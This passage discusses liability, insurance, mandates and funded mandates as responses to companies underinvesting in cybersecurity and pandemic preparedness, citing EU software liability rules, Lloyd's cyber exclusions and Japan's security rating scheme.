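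Liability directly addresses the problem in the Gordon-Loeb example. If the company had to compensate its customers and suppliers in full, it would choose the $7 million budget without an official telling it to. But a company worth $50 million can't pay a $300 million claim, and no court could recover the cost of a pandemic. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules make software makers liable for defective products that injure people or damage their property. The rules don't cover the losses of business customers, and they exempt free software supplied outside a business. That exemption is sensible because a hobbyist threatened with lawsuits would probably stop maintaining the program.

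Insurers can charge less to customers with offline backups and secure logins, which gives small firms a reason to adopt them. But insurance works badly for catastrophes. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that cripple a country, the attacks that would do the most harm. The World Bank's pandemic insurance paid out about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, after the virus had reached most of the world. The G20 panel concludes that pandemic bonds and insurance have merit but are not yet a major source of money.

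Mandates work faster on reluctant companies, but a firm may take money from a useful precaution to meet a less useful rule. Standards can also take years to write, while threats change within weeks. Japan is introducing a scheme that gives companies three to five stars for security. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, model how firms would respond. They find that generous subsidies for the first level can leave firms stuck there, because the next level then looks expensive for what it adds. The result comes from a simulation, not observed behaviour, but it suggests that governments should also subsidise improvement beyond the minimum.

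A mandate without money can also harm the organisations it should protect, for example if a rural hospital has to employ fewer nurses to pay for new network equipment. FAS proposes a funded mandate, under which critical employers that receive federal emergency-preparedness grants would have to keep a respirator for each essential worker and could use the grants to buy them. Governments could attach similar conditions to money for hospital computers, such as keeping an offline backup and proving once a year that staff can restore it.
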